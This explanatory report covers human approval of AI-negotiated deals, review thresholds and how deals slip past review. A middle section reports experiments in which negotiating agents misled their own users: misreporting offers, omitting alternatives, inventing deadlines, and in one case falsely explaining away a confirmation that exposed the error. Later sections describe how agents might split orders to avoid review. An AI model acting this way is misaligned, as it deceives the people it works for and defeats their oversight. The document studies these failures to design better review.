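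In the documentation's example, the employee sees the buyer's name, the product (advertising on streaming television), a price of $32.50 per thousand views, a total of $162,500 and the recommendation to accept. She can approve, reject or change the terms, for example by asking for $38 and a minimum of two million views. This is enough for her to catch a bad price but not a bad cancellation clause, because she sees no contract wording.

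The approval step is optional, and unless the publisher has switched it on, the software applies the AI recommendation without human approval. Publishers can't yet limit the step to large deals, because rules based on deal value are only planned. The documentation gives automatic approval below $10,000 as an example of this future feature, not as a limit that any publisher is known to use.

A pending approval expires after 24 hours unless the publisher chooses a different period. The software then removes the proposal from the list and rejects any later decision on it. The deal therefore fails if nobody responds, whereas a deal with a cancellation period stands unless someone cancels it. Expiry also protects the publisher from approving outdated terms. When the employee decides, the software restores the saved negotiation and applies her answer without evaluating the proposal again, so after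 a long delay she could accept a price that no longer makes sense.

The time limit can also cause good deals to expire. Email and Slack alerts were still only planned, so someone has to check the list. With the default setting, a proposal that arrives at six on Friday evening expires on Saturday, before an employee who works Monday to Friday has a chance to approve it. A publisher could set the limit to 72 hours, but then every buyer might have to wait that long for an answer, and the terms would have more time to become outdated.

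### "Renew at up to 3% more"

Suppose a firm pays €40,000 a year for machine maintenance and can leave with one month's notice. The manager tells the agent to "renew at up to 3% more". The supplier offers to renew at 3% more (€41,200 a year) with the same notice period, or at 2% more (€40,800) if the firm commits for three years with no right to leave early. An agent that looks only at the price takes the 2% offer and can truthfully report that it beat the limit.

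The firm saves €400 a year, or €1,200 over the three years. But if it closes the factory after one year, it could owe €81,600 in fees for the remaining two. Under the other offer, a month's notice would have cost about €3,400. If the chance of closing is one in ten, losing the right to leave costs the firm about €7,800 on average, more than six times what it can save.

The limit that the manager approved in advance doesn't catch this deal, and AP2 wouldn't have caught it either. The conditions in version 0.2 cover matters such as the merchant, the items, the amount, the total budget and the payment date, but not contract clauses. AP2 is for shopping rather than maintenance contracts, but the same gap affects shopping. In the sneaker example, the merchant's signed checkout includes a 30-day return policy. If the shop had offered no returns, the hash would have recorded that, and the purchase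 would still have met every condition the buyer signed.

Developers can add new kinds of condition to AP2 if they define exactly how a program should check them. Defining the check is easy for a notice period of at most 30 days but much harder for a clause that lets the firm leave "for good cause".

A manager who approves the deal herself could catch the clause if her screen shows it. If she sees only "2% increase, limit 3%", she will probably approve and think the agent has done well. She can refuse in seconds if the screen shows that the firm would lose its right to leave. Someone who reviews the contract a month later would find the clause too late to escape it, unless the firm had negotiated a right to cancel. The reviewer could still correct the instruction before the agent renews other contracts.

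The firm might argue that "renew" meant renewing on the old terms, and that the agent therefore had no authority to accept a three-year contract. A human buyer should probably have understood the instruction that way. But the supplier never saw the instruction, so the contract probably binds the firm, as it did in Dana's case.

A better instruction would be "renew on the existing terms, with a price increase of up to 3%, and ask me about any other change". This puts every change the manager didn't think of into the ask-first band. Software can compare the new contract with the old one and hold the deal if anything except the price and the dates is different. Suppliers often revise their standard wording, so at first the manager would have to review many harmless changes, such as a new address for invoices. She could then let the agent accept those alone, but still require it to ask about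 any change to the right to end the contract.

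## How an approval step changes the negotiation

Approval comes after the bargaining, but both sides may expect it. A supplier who knows that a manager must still approve the deal may make different offers, and an agent that has to report to someone may bargain differently.

### Why it can help to need permission

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller won't believe that he would rather lose the house than pay more. Schelling's answer is for the buyer to bind himself to that limit, for example by making an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

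An agent can serve the same purpose. Suppose a board of directors has authorised its agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board can't meet again for several months. Arguing with the agent is then pointless, but the limit helps the board only if the seller knows about it and can't reach anyone who could change it. A seller who can reach such a person will go to them instead. In the case of the bet, the seller could pay whoever took it a small sum to cancel it.

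An approval button on a phone is therefore a poor substitute for Schelling's board. If Marta's agent says it can't go below €200 without asking her, the buyer will reply, "Then ask her." A fixed limit that nobody can change in time gives the agent a stronger bargaining position than a price range in which it must ask first.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Governments bargain with each other, and each then needs approval at home, perhaps from a parliament or labour unions. Putnam called all the deals that would win this approval a side's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

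A stricter signer can get a better price, but if she is too strict she gets no deal. Suppose Marta would approve any price of €150 or more for her bicycle and the buyer would pay up to €220. If they split the difference, the price is €185. If the buyer becomes convinced that Marta will refuse anything below €190, the range shrinks to between €190 and €220, and splitting the difference gives €205. But if she really insists on €230, no price suits both of them and the sale fails.

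Marta gains the extra €20 only because of what the buyer believes. Negotiators therefore like to talk about how hard their own side is to please. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. According to Putnam, a negotiator should ideally convince the other side that the current offer is certain to win approval and that a slightly worse one probably won't.

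This advantage won't last if approval is only a formality. A supplier that has seen the manager approve forty deals out of forty has little reason to fear a refusal on the next one.

Even a real constraint doesn't help on every issue. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys later concluded from a mathematical study that divisions within a negotiator's side help on points the two negotiators dispute, while unity helps on points where they agree. If a firm and its supplier argue about the price but both want early delivery, a quarrel among the firm's managers about delivery dates only hinders the negotiation.

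### What the counterparty may do in return

A counterparty that doubts a deal will be approved may want compensation for the risk. Suppose a supplier would earn €10,000 from an order but sees a one in five chance that the manager will refuse it. Its expected earnings are €8,000, and to raise them to €10,000 it would need terms that earn it €12,500 if the order goes ahead. Putnam adds that the counterparty has a reason to exaggerate its doubts, because this may get it a better offer.

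The supplier may also hold back its best price for a second round. Suppose it would sell 300 pumps for €190 each but expects the manager to refuse the first deal and ask for a slightly better one. It can then offer the agent €200. Pushing back gets the manager a price that the agent might have obtained immediately with full authority, and a manager who approves the first deal without looking pays €3,000 more than necessary.

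Putnam also notes in a footnote that if the people who vote on a deal know the other side could concede more, it can be rational for them to reject a good deal and wait for a better one. He left this out of his main argument because he thought people at home usually know little about the other side's limits. Many managers also know little about their suppliers' limits, so suppliers may hold back less than the theory suggests.

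Letting the signer only accept or refuse can discourage a second round of negotiation. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed in trade talks to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress did not approve the change. A 1974 trade law then guaranteed future agreements a yes-or-no vote, so that Congress couldn't rewrite them piece by piece. IAB Tech Lab's approval screen instead lets the publisher's employee ask for a higher price. Buyers who often deal with that publisher may learn to start with low offers. They would have less reason to if the employee could only accept or refuse, but then the employee couldn't correct one bad term in an otherwise good deal.

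The counterparty may also walk away while waiting for approval. If Marta's agent tells the buyer early that she has to approve the price, he can decide whether to wait or look elsewhere.

### People who answer to someone

Experiments suggest that people bargain harder when they have to answer to others. According to Bouwman, van Thiel and colleagues (2018), a 1984 study by Orly Ben-Yoav and Dean Pruitt found that negotiators are more "contentious" when they expect to be held accountable. *Groups and solos in context* (O'Connor, 1997) found the same for people who negotiated alone. In teams, members shared the pressure, so each felt little responsibility for the result.

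When the people a negotiator represents take a hard line, the negotiator may win a larger share but overlook trades that would benefit both sides. Accountability also changes how people react to a deadline. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports a laboratory experiment in which time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but having to answer to others altered that effect. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that a deadline will make its representative more willing to compromise.

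These negotiators were people who might care what others thought of them, so a language model might not react the same way.

### AI agents with a user to report to

Pan and colleagues tested this in 11,200 runs across seven negotiation games and eight models. In half the runs, both agents had their users' preferences in their instructions and bargained alone. In the other half, one agent had to learn the preferences from its simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal.

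The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was about 36% in a game about the price of a single item and 26% in a game about splitting $100. The side with a user gained no significant advantage in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods, such as food, water and firewood. Players in those games also have to find trades that suit both sides, which holding out doesn't achieve.

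Agents with a user did hold out longer. They made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and in six of the seven games they conceded less at a time. They also used a crude form of Schelling's tactic, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed limit in about 17% of runs, compared with 3% for agents without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Using this tactic had almost no relation to the payout.

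The agents also misled their own users at least once in 14.3% of runs, mostly by misreporting an offer or leaving out an important alternative. Less often, they claimed to have done something they hadn't done or invented a deadline. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If those rates applied to the firm with 1,000 contracts, its manager would receive misleading reports on 16 deals a year with Terra and 500 with Haiku.

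Misleading the user didn't improve the payout, and neither did misleading the other side. The share of agents that misled the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5% when the agent had a user.

One run shows how an approval step can catch a false report. The other side offered the user two hats, but the agent reported the offer as two hats and a ball, and the user told it to accept. When the agent then asked for final consent, the software attached the actual terms, which didn't include the ball. The agent's private reasoning shows that it had noticed its mistake, but it told the user that the system's confirmation request was for a different deal. The user saw that the ball was missing and refused. If the user had seen only the agent's account, the user would probably have consented.

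Pan and colleagues also varied how much the user took part. A passive user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Another gave real guidance before the bargaining began and was passive after that.

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled the user |
|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Active only before the bargaining | +7.0% | 8.8% |
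| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% |

Passive users' presence changed their payout by too little to distinguish from zero, and their agents still misled them in about one run in twelve. A manager who leaves everything to the agent and then approves the result is in much the same position. Her presence doesn't get the firm a better price, and the deal she approves may differ from the one the agent described.

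The gain seems to come from the user's guidance rather than from the power to refuse. In a further test on four models, users who could refuse the final deal raised the payout by 24.0%, and users who couldn't raised it by 22.5%. (Both figures are higher than 13.7% because the test covered only some of the models and games.) This gives little reason to expect a better price merely from adding an approval button. However, it doesn't test Schelling's tactic, which needs a person who is out of reach, because these agents could consult their users at any turn.

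Removing the consent step also reduced the share of runs in which agents misled their users from 13.4% to 4.3%, probably because agents had one less occasion to describe the deal. This is a weak reason to drop the step, because without it the agent with the hats could have closed the deal while its user still expected a ball. Letting users read the whole exchange between the agents didn't make the agents more truthful. They misled those users in 13.9% of runs, although a careful user could have checked the agents' claims against the exchange.

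The users in all these games were simulated, and real people may give worse guidance or notice more. Pan and colleagues got similar results when they used two other models as the user in two of the games. A language model also labelled the misleading behaviour, and its labels matched one researcher's fairly closely on a sample of 20 negotiations. Every game had only two sides, and the experiment doesn't show why having a user makes agents less truthful.

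### Advisers, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. Qian and colleagues had used the same game to compare people with language models.

Every participant played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model, and decided at each turn whether to use that help. As an adviser, the model suggested a move, which the participant could submit, change or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move the participant had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move for the participant, who couldn't veto it.

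Afterwards, 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. The rest wanted no AI help. Yet only the delegate seemed to make groups better off. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the best possible total gain. Groups with access to a delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, compared with less than 1 point more for the adviser and about 3 for the coach. The delegate result is only suggestive, because it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

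The adviser is the closest of the three to an approval step, since the AI proposes and the person decides. Among the trades that went through, those proposed with its help created about a fifth more joint gain than those participants proposed alone. But participants used it for only 55% of their proposals, and they changed 29% of its suggestions before submitting them. When they did, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Zhu and colleagues call this a "human filter".

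The experiment's design may explain some of this. The model took about 11 seconds to respond and participants had only 60 seconds for each proposal, so those with an adviser had little time to think. The cautious, even trades that people prefer may also help keep a business relationship friendly, which the chip game doesn't measure.

Both experiments suggest that the value of a person's involvement depends on what the parties are negotiating. When Pan and colleagues' agents negotiated a single price, a user's guidance usually helped. When there were several goods to trade, guidance made no clear difference, and in the chip game people often set aside good proposals. A supplier contract with a price, a notice period and a delivery date is more like the trading games. A manager may do better to explain at the start which terms matter most, then use her approval to stop bad deals rather than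 adjust acceptable ones.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise that they haven't tested. The agent would go ahead unless the user vetoed its move within a set time. This would leave the user in control, but it would save little effort if she felt she had to check every move. A supplier who knew about the veto would also still have a reason to hold back a better price, because they could expect a second round.

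## Choosing which deals a person must review

A purchasing manager who spends an hour on one contract has an hour less for the others. Reviewing a deal is worthwhile only if the review is likely to save the firm more than it costs.

### When a review pays for itself

Seven quantities matter for any one deal:

- p, the chance that the deal is bad
- L, the loss if a bad deal goes through
- d, the catch rate
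- c, the cost of the reviewer's time
- k, the cost of the delay
- f, the false rejection rate
- G, the gain the firm loses when the reviewer refuses a good deal

If nobody reviews the deal, the firm can expect to lose p × L on average. A review prevents the share d of that loss, so it is worth p × L × d. It costs c + k whether the deal is good or bad. There is also a chance of (1 − p) × f that the deal is good and the reviewer refuses it anyway, which costs the firm G. Review therefore pays when

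p × L × d > c + k + (1 − p) × f × G

In the firm with 1,000 contracts, 2% of deals are bad. Suppose a bad deal costs the firm 20% of the deal's value, and a reviewer paid €60 an hour catches 60% of bad deals by spending an hour on each contract. If we ignore delay and false rejections, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.24%, of the deal's value. On a €25,000 deal, that saving equals the €60 cost of the review, so the firm should review deals worth more than €25,000.

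Suppose the reviewer also refuses 2% of good deals, and each refusal costs the firm 5% of the deal's value. These mistakes cost 0.098% of value on average, which reduces the net saving to 0.142% and raises the threshold to about €42,000.

If the same reviewer catches only 10% of bad deals, the review saves 0.04% of value and the false rejections still cost 0.098%. Both amounts grow in proportion to the size of the deal, so review loses money on contracts of any size. With these numbers, a reviewer has to catch about a quarter of bad deals before review is worthwhile.

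Delay can matter as much as the reviewer's wages. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical study of when agents should interrupt a person, calculates the cost of waiting by multiplying the expected wait by the cost of each period. If the manager has a one in eight chance of answering in any given hour, the agent waits eight hours on average. If each hour of delay costs €5, waiting adds €40 to each review and raises the original €25,000 threshold to about €42,000. The study also allows an agent to keep looking for the answer itself while it waits. A negotiating agent could use that time to ask the supplier to remove a doubtful clause.

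The threshold is very sensitive to p, which few firms know. If 1% of deals are bad instead of 2%, the €25,000 threshold doubles.

### More reviews, less protection

The firm has 100 large contracts averaging €200,000 and 900 small ones averaging €10,000. Reviewing all of them, regardless of the threshold, may seem safer. The table does not include false rejections or delay.

| Contracts reviewed | Catch rate | Bad deals stopped | Loss prevented | Cost of review |
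|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 large | 60% | 1.2 | €48,000 | €6,000 |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 12 | €69,600 | €60,000 |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 2 | €11,600 | €60,000 |

Even if the catch rate stays at 60%, the 900 extra reviews cost €54,000 and prevent only €21,600 of loss. If the rate falls to 10%, the firm pays ten times as much as it would to review only the large contracts and prevents about a quarter as much loss. Reviewing everything would then stop two bad deals a year instead of 1.2, but most of the two would be small, so a count of bad deals stopped would be misleading.

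The fall to 10% is an assumption, but catch rates do tend to drop as volume rises. Reviewers can give every item the time it needs only if the number of items multiplied by the time per item doesn't exceed their available time (Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). Otherwise, they must skip some items or hurry through them all.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer tires. The test used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing software or deleting files. A program gave each action a risk score, sent those above a cut-off to a simulated reviewer and let the rest go ahead. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

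| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the reviewer did better when some actions went through without her review, although a few of those were dangerous. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often. The best shares to review are probably high because Turan labeled two thirds of the test actions dangerous. A firm where 2% of deals are bad would want to send its manager a far smaller share.

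Targeted review can also raise the share of problems that reviewers catch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which targeted review detected about 15% more than blanket review, with false alarms held at 1%. The gain might not hold at another false alarm rate.

### Setting the threshold and the staffing together

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts while other work waits. In their model, each minute of checking removes the same fraction of the risk that remains, so the first minutes achieve the most. A reviewer should start checking only if the chance of an error exceeds

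θ / (κ × K)

Here θ is the cost of an hour of her time, κ measures how quickly checking removes risk, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. This closely resembles the firm's rule, which is to review when p exceeds c / (d × L), assuming no delay or false rejections.

Here, though, θ depends on the queue. An hour she spends on one draft delays every draft behind it, so each hour of review causes more total delay as the queue grows. When Bartolucci and Vivo raised the share of risky drafts in one numerical example, the average wait more than doubled and the threshold for review rose from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. Even though the reviewers were making the best use of their time, they let more drafts through unchecked when risky drafts were more common.

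The firm's €25,000 threshold therefore suits only one workload. If the manager's hour is worth €120 at the end of the quarter because other deals are waiting, the threshold rises to €50,000. The firm can accept the higher threshold, or bring in a second reviewer and keep the old one. Guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, titled *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would show when the firm has to choose.

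A firm can also use the model to decide where to spend extra hours of review. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of bad deals in an hour, and enough checking would eventually find every problem. She would catch about 9% in six minutes and 84% in two hours. If the firm has already spent 100 hours on its large contracts, a second hour on each would prevent another €19,200 of loss, compared with about €3,500 if those 100 hours were spread over the small contracts instead.

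Hiring more reviewers may not help for long if the number of deals keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito writes about patent offices and courts, which can't control how much work people send them. A firm can limit the work more easily because it decides how many negotiations its agent starts.

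### Why price alone is a poor trigger

Price is a convenient way to choose deals for review because software can read it from almost any deal. But it predicts how much a bad deal would lose only if bad deals always lose about the same share of their value, and it is a weak sign of whether a deal is bad.

Suppose a firm orders €30,000 of standard pumps, which it can return within a month for a 5% fee, and €8,000 of custom parts that nobody else would buy. A mistake in the pump order costs €1,500 if the firm notices within the month, while a mistake in the parts order could cost the full €8,000. If 2% of orders are bad and the manager catches 60% of those, her review saves an average of €18 on the pumps and €96 on the parts. Yet if she reviews only orders above €25,000, she will see the pump order and not the parts order.

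Contract length causes the same problem. A service at €900 a month is a small commitment if the firm can leave with a month's notice, but it commits the firm to €32,400 if the firm must stay for three years.

The amount the firm would have to pay if it changed its mind the day after signing reflects both how irreversible a deal is and how long it lasts. That amount is €1,500 for the pumps, €8,000 for the parts, and either €900 or €32,400 for the service. If a bad deal costs the firm the whole amount, review is worth its cost above €5,000, because 2% of €5,000 multiplied by 60% is €60. The manager would then review the parts and the three-year service. The firm should also keep the price threshold, because a right to return overpriced pumps helps only if someone notices the price.

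Suppose the agent buys a small software tool for €500 under terms that require the firm to indemnify the supplier without limit, that is, to cover the supplier's losses, however large. If the loss were 20% of the price, a review would save €1.20 on average. But if one such contract in 2,000 leads to a claim of €1 million, the expected loss is €500. A reviewer who has a 60% chance of stopping the deal then saves €300 on average, five times the €60 cost of her review. The review is worth even more to a firm that could not survive a €1 million claim.

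The US government has met this problem in its own small purchases. The Department of Justice (2012) concluded that an official with contracting authority who accepts online terms of service containing an open-ended indemnity breaks the Anti-Deficiency Act, which stops agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided. According to a Department of Energy notice, an official can break it just by opening a social media account for the agency. A standard government contract clause, *52.232-39 Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013), now makes such terms unenforceable against the government, but a private firm can't count on similar protection.

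The Department of Justice's *Indemnification Agreements and the Anti-Deficiency Act* requires a stated limit on the amount of indemnities that agencies give their contractors. A firm could adopt a similar rule that its agent can't accept a deal with uncapped liability without human approval. The rule would need a short list of exceptions, because many ordinary contracts leave liability for fraud uncapped.

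**Unusual clauses** are a better sign of a bad deal. Suppose software compares each small contract with the firm's standard wording and flags 80% of the 18 bad ones and 5% of the 882 good ones, about 58 contracts in all. Reviewing those would cost €3,500 and prevent about €17,000 of loss. Reviewing all 900 would cost €54,000 and prevent €21,600.

The trigger is worth using only if it rarely flags harmless wording. If it flagged 40% of the good contracts, the manager would have about 367 contracts to read. Reading them would cost €22,000 and still prevent only €17,000 of loss. The firm would do better to let the agent accept common harmless changes, as in the maintenance example, than to drop the trigger.

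**New counterparties.** Suppose 10% of first orders from new suppliers are bad, instead of 2%. On a €3,000 order with a 20% loss, a review saves €36, which is still less than it costs. If the firm has to pay in advance and could lose the full €3,000, the review saves €180. A new supplier that requires payment in advance is therefore a better trigger for review than a new supplier alone.

Sometimes the agent can solve the problem without a person. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a way for agents to check their plans against company rules. In one of its scenarios, an agent is about to contact an unverified supplier but finds a verified one instead and carries on. This takes none of the manager's time, although the verified supplier might charge more.

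**The agent's own confidence.** An agent can ask a person for help when it is unsure. How unsure it should be before asking depends on the penalty assigned to each question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates this threshold for a robot that has failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If the penalty is 1 unit, the robot should ask when its diagnosis has less than an 82% chance of being right. The threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

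The calculation requires the agent's actual chance of being right, which may differ from its stated confidence. A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. If it estimates its chance of being right at 80%, it will act, even though asking has the lower expected cost. Similarly, an agent that has misunderstood its mandate may be confident about a bad deal.

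Overall accuracy doesn't determine how much review an agent needs, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 1,000 deals, the first system would need 96 more reviews. A firm should add a review when confidence is low, but never skip one because confidence is high.

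### What published rules would catch

Many published rules combine several of these triggers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build agents, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as common ones. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives a formula that requires the agent to ask a person if its chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. A deal within the spending limit therefore still needs review if it meets either of the other conditions.

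The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, including any that may create liability. Its triggers for approval also include irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price. One example of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. A firm could similarly flag a deal for review if its notice period is twice the usual length.

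AWS sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility, with no price threshold. An agent can take low-risk, reversible actions alone. It can take medium-risk actions if it tells someone, and it needs approval for anything high-risk or irreversible.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a rule in which software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then approves anything on an allowed list, and sends everything else to a person.

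In these rules, "irreversible" can cover almost everything a negotiating agent does. Roitman's examples include making purchases, and IMDA's include making payments and sending messages. Taken literally, both rules would send the manager all 1,000 contracts, and Roitman's spending limit would never matter for a purchase. The same problem arises in another scenario, from *Think Before You Act*, where a $45,000 order goes to a manager because it is irreversible and above a $10,000 threshold. The threshold has no effect if every order counts as irreversible.

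The next table therefore takes "irreversible" to mean expensive to undo, and sets any spending limit at €25,000.

| Rule | €30,000 of returnable pumps | €8,000 of custom parts | €500 contract with unlimited indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price threshold alone | Review | No review | No review |
| Roitman | Review | Review | No review if the agent is confident and the firm can cancel |
| IMDA | Review if the user set the limit | Review | Review, because it may create liability |
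| AWS, three tiers | Probably only a notice | Review | Review if the firm classes it as high-risk |
| Huang and Zhou | Review unless on the allowed list | Review unless on the allowed list | Review unless on the allowed list |

The rules also differ in how they treat a problem nobody foresaw. Under Roitman's formula, a deal with such a problem goes ahead unless it meets one of the conditions, while Huang and Zhou's rule sends it to a person unless someone has decided in advance that deals of that type are safe. Their rule is safer for contracts, where a supplier can always invent a new clause, but it gives the manager more work.

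### A few rules or a risk score

A firm could instead have software estimate the expected loss on each deal and send the manager the deals with the highest estimates. In principle this method is better because it applies the review formula directly. It could also flag a deal with a fairly new supplier, a fairly long term and a slightly odd price, even if none of these would trigger a rule alone.

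Most firms lack the data. The example firm has about 20 bad deals a year and finds only some of them, which leaves very little to train or test a score on. People may also disagree about which deals are bad. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 coding actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. The risk scores in that test were also weak. To let no dangerous action through, the software had to send the reviewer nearly all the safe ones as well.

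A score that adds up points may also let a low price cancel out an unlimited indemnity. If a language model calculates the score after reading the supplier's messages, the supplier can use them to try to influence the score. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore recommends that fixed rules make the decision and check any assessment a model adds.

Fixed rules only catch risks that someone has thought of. IMDA prefers them for higher-risk actions but accepts that a model can work better where a risk is hard to define. For example, a model could flag a strange clause for review, as long as it can't clear a deal that the rules have stopped.

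For most firms, a short allowed list is a sensible start. The agent could close a deal alone if it meets all of these conditions:

- The total value is below €25,000.
- Leaving the day after signing would cost less than €5,000.
- Liability has a cap, apart from the listed exceptions.
- The wording matches the standard contract or an approved variation.
- The firm has bought from the supplier before, or pays only after delivery.

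The manager would see every other deal, with the failed condition marked to show her where to look first. A longer list could be more precise, but Huang and Zhou warn that very fine distinctions become a burden to maintain.

Each condition also adds to her workload. Suppose she has 100 hours a year and prevents €48,000 of loss by spending them on the 100 large contracts. The firm then adds the clause check, which gives her 58 small contracts to review as well. If she spreads the same 100 hours over all 158, her catch rate falls from 60% to about 44% on Bartolucci and Vivo's curve, and she still prevents only about €48,000. With 58 more hours, which would cost about €3,500, she would prevent €65,000.

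## How deals escape review

A review threshold can change which deals get made. Suppose the firm's manager reviews every order of €25,000 or more, and the agent closes smaller ones on its own. A larger order has to wait for her and may fall through in the meantime, so an agent built to finish quickly and a supplier in a hurry both do better by staying under the limit, even if neither intends to deceive anyone.

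### Three routes past a limit

A large purchase can escape review when an agent makes it as several smaller ones. For example, the firm needs 200 pumps at €200 each, a €40,000 order that the manager would review. But the agent is instructed to restock whenever supplies run low, so it buys 100 pumps now and 100 three weeks later. Each order costs €20,000, and she sees neither. On the earlier figures, reviewing the whole purchase would have saved the firm €96 on average for €60 of her time. Reviewing either half would have saved only €48, so neither order looks worth reviewing.

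A deal can also end up just under the limit for review. Suppose a supplier quotes €26,000 for a machine with a two-year warranty. The agent asks how to bring the total below €25,000, and the supplier offers €24,900 with a one-year warranty. If the second year of cover was worth €2,000, the firm has given up €2,000 to save €1,100. A simple discount of €1,100 would have produced the same total, so the total alone doesn't show that the firm lost a year of cover.

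Finally, cost can move from the price into a clause that the rule doesn't count. Another supplier offers a packaging machine for €27,000 with free repairs for three years, or for €24,500 with a €450 charge for each repair visit. If the machine needs ten visits, the second offer costs €29,000. But under a rule that counts only the purchase price, the manager reviews just the first offer.

A buyer can lose money on a sound contract if nobody checks the delivery. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which language models run a simulated business, one supplier charges for the full quantity but ships only part of it. An agent based on GPT-5.5 placed three orders with this supplier, the smallest for 150 units. Six days later, an arrival notice listed only 103 packs of ibuprofen. The agent never compared the warehouse's stock with its orders.

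### What happens just below the line

Governments provide the best evidence on thresholds, because many publish both their contracts and the values at which stricter purchasing rules begin.

In July 2006, the Czech Republic introduced contract-value limits below which officials could choose which firms to invite to bid, as long as they invited at least five. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, compared officials' estimates of contract values before and after the reform, using more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, contracts clustered just below the new limits, most strongly in construction. The excess was 1,364 contracts, about 11% of those that went through the easier procedure.

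Among the contracts clustered just below the limit, the winner was three times as likely to be a company with hidden owners. In construction, these companies' contracts just below the limit also cost about 9 percentage points more, relative to the official estimate, than those of other firms. The more expensive contracts may have covered more valuable work, but the data didn't include the quality of the work.

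A liking for round numbers probably doesn't explain the cluster of purchases just below the limits in Colombia, where limits depend on each public body's budget and rise every January with the minimum wage. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) examined about 512,000 purchases and found that the cluster moved with the limit each year. Just below the limit for the simplest procedure, there were 49,631 more purchases than a smooth pattern would predict. This excess made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the limit. At the higher limit where full public tenders begin, the excess was 3,157 purchases, or 63%. In Chile, the cluster at one limit disappeared after the government abolished that limit in 2024.

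Officials usually set these estimates before any supplier has made an offer. Company takeovers are closer to deals negotiated by AI agents, because two parties bargain over the value. In the United States, buyers must notify the antitrust agencies of takeovers above a certain value. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more takeovers than expected just below the values that trigger review.

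### How buyers get under it

Reducing a contract's value and splitting it affect the distribution of contract values differently. A reduced contract moves from just above the limit to just below it, so the number of contracts missing above should match the excess below. Splitting creates extra contracts, and the original purchase may have been far above the limit. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, used this difference to study purchases by Colombia's national government. They concluded that officials mainly reduced values at the lower limit, while splitting seemed to be more common at the higher one.

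Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, whose data include local governments, searched for split orders at the lower limit by looking for similar purchases by the same public body within 45 days. Purchases just below the limit were only 0.6 percentage points more likely than other small purchases to have a match from the same supplier, on a base of 2%. The shortage of purchases just above the limit accounted for only 31% of the excess just below it. So neither splitting orders nor lowering their values can explain most of the excess. Officials may have moved many purchases from other procedures because the simple one was so easy.

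Some of the cost is added back after signing. Colombian law lets officials add up to half of a contract's original value later, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that 46.2% of the contracts clustered below the tender limit ended up above it. In *Easing Renegotiation Rules in Public Procurement*, De Jaegher, Šoltés and Titl (2023) found that winning bids fell after a Czech reform made public contracts easier to renegotiate, but later changes made up the difference, so final prices stayed the same.

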